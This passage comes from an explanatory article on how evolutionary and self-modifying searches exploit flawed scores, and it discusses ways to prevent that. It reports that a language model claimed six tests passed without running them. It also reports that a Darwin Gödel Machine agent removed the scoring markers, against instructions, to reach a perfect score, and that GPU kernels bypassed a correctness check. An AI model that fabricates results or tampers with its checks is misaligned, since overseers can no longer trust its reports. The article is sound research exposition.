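| No self-modification: the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. Self-modification often goes wrong, and even in the full system only 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code. An archive lets the search return to an earlier agent after a bad change. It also preserves changes that help only later. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestry includes two drops in score. A search that always modified the highest scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage.

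The third row is the best evidence that the agents became better at modifying agents as well as at the benchmark. When the first agent made every change, scores rose early and then levelled off. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent (standard deviation 2.3 points), so the gaps in the Polyglot column are probably too large to be due to chance. The SWE-bench gaps are less certain because Zhang and colleagues repeated only the Polyglot runs.

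### A perfect score without the markers

When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that ran the SWE-bench agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that did this less.

To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. The model's input includes earlier tool calls, so when the model wrote a fake call, it tended to copy the markers too. The scoring code searched the model's own text for the markers and, if it found any, recorded a made-up call.

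Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for having no detectable invented calls, and then a second if the model used tools every time the program called it. The final score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

This invented example shows how the test could go wrong:

| Agent | Invented tool calls | Markers in the model's text | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
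| Original | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| No longer writes markers | 3 | 0 | Passes |

In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent reached the maximum of 2 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the scoring code looked for with a different log format, although it had been instructed not to change them. The scoring code then found no markers, but the model still tended to invent tool calls.

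The archive keeps the history of every agent's code, so Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score to this change. They published the change and classified it as "objective hacking", their term for an exploit.

It is less clear whether the language model was trying to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and a comment in the altered program describes the change as a move to a structured format. A programmer might make the same change to tidy up a log. The model broke an explicit instruction, but the change would have received a perfect score whatever the reason for it.

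Hiding the scoring code seems to have helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw objective hacking more often when agents could read it. However, they give no rates, and the published example is one agent from one experiment. It shows that hiding the code does not always prevent objective hacking, but not how often the hacking occurs.

### Keeping the measurement out of reach

Sakana's kernels had no permission to change the evaluator. They exploited an error in how it handled memory, and would fail once Sakana corrected the error. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the scoring code worked as written, but it depended on markers, and each agent could edit the program that wrote them. Correcting the scoring code would not have been enough while the agents could still edit that program.

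One solution would be to have a separate program run the tools and keep its own record, which no agent could change. If the model reported six passing tests and the record showed none, the report would be false regardless of its format. The test should also require evidence of success. The original test treated missing markers as a good sign, so it couldn't distinguish removing the markers from solving the problem.

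The two cases are not always clearly distinct. A kernel that shares memory with its evaluator may be able to influence the result even without permission to edit the evaluator's code. Running candidates in a separate process would reduce this risk but would not remove other bugs.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends that before scoring a program, users search it for functions that could reach outside it and check that the code around the evolving part is unchanged. It also recommends testing the winners on data that the search has not used, and using fixed random seeds. Fixed seeds make scores easier to compare but give every candidate the same inputs. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to respond to inputs like that, so the test on new data is especially important.

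Checking for unchanged code works less well for self-modifying agents, because they are supposed to change their own programs. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving such systems a part that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. Their agents already had no control over the archive or the choice of parents, but they propose letting future versions rewrite those too. That might speed up improvement, but an agent could then also gain more offspring by changing the selection rule, without getting better at programming.

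## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This table sets fifteen of the cases side by side. "Not reported" means that the published accounts do not say.

| Intended goal | Actual score | What the search found | Kind | How people noticed | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk | Average ground speed | Tall bodies that fell over | Misspecified fitness | Not reported | Letting bodies settle before scoring |
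| Simulated creatures that jump | Height reached by the block that started lowest | Poles that somersaulted | Misspecified fitness | Scores rose almost tenfold | Not reported |
| Brakes that stop aircraft gently | Low mechanical stress | Forces so large that the number rolled over to zero | Evaluator bug | Near-perfect scores came too soon | Not reported |
| A circuit that tells two tones apart | Difference in average output | A circuit that used physical quirks of one chip | Valid surprise | Thompson disabled parts of it | None needed at the usual temperature |
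| A 25 kHz oscillator | Strength, steadiness and frequency of the output | Amplifiers of nearby radio signals | Misspecified fitness | Unsteady output on an oscilloscope | Not reported |
| A satellite antenna | Simulated gain and reflection | A crooked wire that met the requirements | Valid surprise | Its odd shape | None needed |
| Programs with correct output | Match with stored answers | A program that deleted the answers | Evaluator bug | Many perfect scores appeared at once | New scoring rules or a ban on the behaviour |
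| Organisms that copy themselves no faster than their parents | Copying rate in a separate test | Organisms that stopped copying during the test | Evaluator bug | Copying rates rose outside the test | Comparing each organism with its ancestors |
| A skilled Q*bert player | Points | A bug that gave endless points | Good play, but an exploit of the benchmark | Not reported | Not reported |
| A player that survives in Doom | Survival time in a learned model | Movements that stopped monsters from firing | Evaluator bug | Low scores in the real game | A more random model |
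| A smaller memory cache | Accuracy on reading tests | A rule that discarded nothing | Misspecified fitness | Not reported | Checking how many tokens the rule kept |
| Fast, correct GPU code | Speed, after a correctness check | Code that bypassed the check | Evaluator bug | Outsiders tested the code | Stricter evaluation code |
| Agents that do not invent tool calls | Markers in the model's text | An agent that removed the markers | Misspecified fitness | Reading the saved code | Not reported |
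| Optimisers for unfamiliar problems | Error on benchmarks centred on zero | Methods drawn to the centre | Misspecified fitness | Moving the optimum | Benchmarks with moved optima |
| Large cap sets | Size of the set | A symmetry nobody had asked for | Valid surprise | Reading the program | None needed |

Every fix in the last column changed the evaluator, and none changed the search algorithm. In four of the cases, the exploit was visible in the numbers, which rose too far, too soon or when they should not have risen at all. People found five other exploits only by examining a solution closely or trying it elsewhere. A false score that is only slightly too high does not look suspicious, so the known cases may overrepresent spectacular exploits.

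### How an exploit takes over

In each case, the search reaches an exploit before it reaches the intended solution, and selection then spreads the exploit through the population.

Lehman and colleagues argue that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the result the researcher wanted. One of their examples is an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who evolved neural networks to learn, by trial and error, which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object, which requires a much simpler network than learning does. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

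A search can also arrive at a valid surprise because it is easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible genotypes produced spinning, while a tiny share produced the textbook design. If one genotype in 100 spins and one in 100,000 follows the textbook (invented figures), random sampling will find a spinner first about 999 times in 1,000. Spinning also turned out to be more robust, but the search found it first because it was more common.

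These examples can't show that exploits are usually easier to reach than honest solutions, because nobody hears about the exploits that no search reaches.

The second step has a simple theory. Günter Rudolph defines takeover time as the expected number of rounds of selection it takes the best candidate to spread from a single copy to the whole population. He credits the idea to Goldberg and Deb. Their paper *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* analyses several schemes, including tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. In a two-way tournament, an inferior candidate wins only if both contestants are inferior. If inferior candidates make up a share Q of the population, their expected share in the next generation is therefore Q².

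In a population of 100 with one exploit, Q starts at 0.99. The exploit's expected share then grows from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 15, 28, 47, 72, 92 and 99 per cent over nine generations. For a population of n and tournaments of size s, the takeover time is approximately

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s,

which is 8.8 generations here. Four-way tournaments halve it to 4.4.

The size of the false score doesn't affect tournament selection, but it does affect selection in proportion to score. There, if the exploit scores 1.5 times as much as every other candidate, the same takeover takes about 23 generations. If it scores ten billion times as much, one generation is enough.

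The formula covers selection but not mutation or crossover, and a valid solution would spread just as fast. A single copy can also be lost by chance. The 100 tournaments make 200 draws, and the probability that none of them picks a particular candidate is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Algorithms that copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation prevent this loss.

Once candidates with false scores take over a population, correctly scored ones appear only as new mutants and lose nearly every tournament. Some algorithms are less prone to this than others. Ishibashi and colleagues kept five separate populations and drew 30 per cent of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths. That may be why their unscreened runs still found valid circle packings despite false scores above ten billion.

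### What the anecdotes can show

Most of the evidence that unintended solutions are common comes from two collections whose organisers were looking for surprises. The 2018 collection contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions. For the 2026 sequel, Dharna and colleagues published a call for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who had already told them such stories. The sequel contains 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new and 10 from the public record. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

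Neither collection gives a rate, because neither counts the projects in which nothing odd happened. The 32 stories could have come from a thousand projects or a hundred thousand. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often they are surprised. The few rates available describe particular systems and vary widely. Kůdela found 47 of 90 optimisers biased towards the centre, while the screening model at Ishibashi's group flagged between 0 and 16.6 per cent of candidates.

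The collections are good evidence for narrower claims. Many of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. The collections show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, explain how particular exploits worked, and sometimes record which early fixes failed.

Dharna and colleagues also conclude that exploits do not depend on the optimisation method. They point to similar exploits under different methods. Sims's creatures evolved to fall over, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks with body shape in a two-dimensional simulator. A six-legged robot evolved to walk without its feet, and a simulated humanoid trained by Sumeet Batra and colleagues learned to push itself along on its hips.

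The last comparison is weaker than it looks. Batra's method uses reinforcement learning, but it builds on novelty search, an idea from evolutionary algorithms. Both it and the method that produced the six-legged walker searched for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. This shared measure could explain the resemblance just as well as any general property of optimisers could.

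Other cases in the sequel do not involve evolutionary algorithms. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs. It hid the details it needed for the reconstruction in the maps, as a pattern too faint for people to see. OpenAI researchers over-optimized a language model for a positive-sentiment score, and it steered every story towards a wedding party.

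Together, these cases make it very plausible that any strong optimiser can exploit a flawed score, but they do not show that all methods do so equally often. In the small experiment with short answers, for example, some reinforcement learning runs ended in nonsense, while none of the evolution strategy runs did.

### Remedies that carry over

Some remedies apply to many systems. Those for the reality gap are probably the best tested, because a physical robot provides an independent check on the simulator.

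A simulator models some features of the world fairly well and gets others wrong. Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, proposed adding noise by varying the unreliable features at random from one trial to the next, and rewarding only controllers that do well every time. Suppose a controller that walks normally scores 6 in every trial, while another scores 10 if the simulated floor is bouncy and 0 if it isn't. In a simulator that always has a bouncy floor, the second controller scores higher. If the floor is bouncy in only one trial out of three, its average drops to 3.3.

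*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* claims that when a simulation is built this way, it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete it is. Jakobi tested the idea with very crude simulations based on look-up tables. Controllers evolved in them worked on two real robots, a small wheeled Khepera with a simple memory task and a camera-guided robot that had to steer towards a triangle and not a square. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. Two or three successes are encouraging but too few to establish that accuracy never matters.

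*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* summarises studies of how much noise to add to simulations. Controllers worked best when the simulated noise matched the real noise, and too much was better than too little. In the Doom experiment, too much randomness in the model also did less harm than too little. Researchers now call the general approach domain randomisation, which *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* traces back to Jakobi's 1998 work.

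Adding noise to a simulation makes it harder for evolution to exploit the simulator's errors. It would not have stopped Sims's creatures from falling over, since a tall body falls under almost any friction or gravity.

In 2013 Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a more direct approach and penalised designs that were likely to transfer badly from simulation to a real robot. They suspected that the top scorers in a simulation often exploit whatever it models worst. Their algorithm occasionally tested a controller on the real robot and measured how far its behaviour differed from the simulation. It used these tests to estimate the difference for every other controller, then optimised for both a high score and a small estimated difference. With about ten tests on the physical robot, it found controllers that performed and transferred well for a wheeled robot finding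 its way and a four-legged robot walking.

Searches with several objectives usually keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all counts. In this invented example, a smaller difference from reality is better:

| Controller | Score in simulation | Difference from reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

B beats C on both measures, so the method discards C. It keeps A and B, although A probably exploits the simulator. The exploit survives but doesn't displace B, and a person can weigh A's extra speed against its worse result on the other measure.

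Peter Bentley used separate criteria in the 1990s, when professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table. He rewarded designs for having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. The search produced several working tables, and one of them, once built, stayed in use for nearly two decades. But extra criteria help only with qualities that someone has thought of, and nobody had thought to limit thickness in the search that produced a lens 20 metres thick.

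Held-out tests can reveal a problem without anyone guessing its exact form, provided they change whatever the solution relies on. Moving the optimum exposed the centre-biased optimisers. In the experiment with food and poison, testing with new objects in the same alternating order would not have revealed the problem. The hidden tests that Gabor and colleagues used on language models had a similar weakness.

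Lehman and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to look at simulated solutions regularly and try to think like someone who wants to cheat the score. They offer no measurements, but Krcah understood his somersaulting poles by watching them. Watching works less well for programs, which are harder to understand at a glance. A second language model can read each candidate instead, though this did not improve the best valid circle packing.

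### Searching for variety

Some evolutionary methods reduce the role of the score or drop it. Kenneth Stanley had the idea for one of them while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by picking the ones they like. He was breeding pictures from one that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make. He and Lehman developed the idea into novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from those before them.

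A common measure of novelty is the average distance between a candidate's behaviour and the most similar behaviours seen so far. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour can be the point where it ends up. If the three nearest earlier end points are 2, 3 and 7 centimetres away, the robot's novelty is 4.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze experiment that Lehman and Stanley designed to test the idea. Evolution has to find a neural network that drives a simulated robot to a goal. The obvious score is how close the robot gets to the goal. But the maze has dead ends near the goal, and the true route first leads away from it. Selecting the closest robots therefore discards those that start along the true route and fills the population with robots stuck in a dead end. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive because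 it steers the search in the wrong direction.

Novelty search stops favouring the dead end once earlier robots have been there. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods over 100 runs each on mazes of this kind. In the hardest maze, neither selection for closeness nor random selection ever reached the goal. Novelty search reached it in 48 runs. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from what recent trends predict, reached it in 67.

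MAP-Elites, by Mouret and Clune, keeps the score but makes candidates compete only with others that behave similarly:

1. Choose some features of behaviour and divide their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. Pick a candidate from an occupied cell and mutate it.
3. Measure the new candidate's behaviour, to find its cell, and its score.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.

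Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a large collection of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly try alternatives if a leg broke. The features were the fractions of time that each foot spent on the ground. With five levels per foot, for example, the grid would have 5^6 = 15,625 cells. With these gaits, the real robot could adapt to damage in less than two minutes.

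MAP-Elites filled the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, although the researchers had assumed this cell would stay empty. In the video, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count against the gait. The gait did what the cell required and is a valid surprise, though a robot that walked this way for long might damage its elbows.

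In another experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around. MAP-Elites found a way to grasp it anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper across the table so fast that the impact forced the fingers open around the box. This defeated the restriction for researchers studying what an arm can do without grasping, but the same behavior might be useful to someone whose gripper had jammed.

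It is unclear whether methods such as MAP-Elites and novelty search reduce exploits or find more of them. In MAP-Elites, an exploit can take over only the cells that match its behaviour, so candidates that solve the task as intended survive in other cells. Novelty search ignores the score, so a falsely high score gives a candidate no advantage.

On the other hand, both methods test the evaluator on unusual candidates that a search for high scores might never reach, and they add a new quantity that can be exploited. In ACES, misleading comments caused a labelling model to assign false labels, which filled most of a MAP-Elites grid with simple puzzles. Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Some prompts were so strange that the classifier judging the answers also made mistakes. It marked safe answers as unsafe, and useless prompts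 filled the archive. Asking a judge to compare answers worked better than having it score each one alone.

Rewards for novelty have a similar weakness in reinforcement learning. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing slightly new images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore.

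Nobody seems to have counted exploits with and without these methods on the same tasks. Variety probably reveals more kinds of exploit and makes any one of them less likely to ruin a run. Evolution can also find workarounds without it. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving a controller for a robot arm by ordinary selection when a bug disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow round, which turned the whole robot. The researchers noticed only because evolution took five times as long as before.

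### Where the fault lies

Many of these failures look like carelessness. Researchers forgot to shuffle the food and poison, to check how many tokens a program returned, or to limit the thickness of a lens. The fix was often short, and a colleague might have suggested it beforehand. If carelessness is the cause, researchers should write better specifications, as engineers learned to write better safety requirements.

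William Punch's team and a group of physicists disagreed about whether the algorithm or the model was at fault for an impossible result. Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by the physicists' own well-tested model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and his team asked why the physicists' model had not ruled that out. After the physicists corrected the model, evolution found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

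Dharna and colleagues think blaming the designer misses the point, because experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes and nobody should fully trust a new one even after extensive testing. Lehman and colleagues add that hindsight makes an exploit look more predictable than it was. Repairs can also open new loopholes, as Krcah's second jumping score did. When OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, the hiders won by running away for ever. The researchers added walls, and later the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get into the hiders' shelters.

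Stanley and Lehman go further and argue that every objective is deceptive if the task is difficult enough, because the steps that lead to success do not look like success. The maze shows how this can happen, but it is a poor test of such a general claim because its designers built it to mislead.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the list of forgotten requirements ever ends. It does for some goals, such as finding cap sets, which a short program can check completely, so a loophole in the checker is a mistake that someone can fix permanently. But "walk" has no definition that a program could check this way, and Taylor and Massey saw that adding conditions until every unwanted movement is gone would defeat part of the purpose of the search.

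Experience seems to help with both kinds of goal. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a score will reward, although even they sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation.
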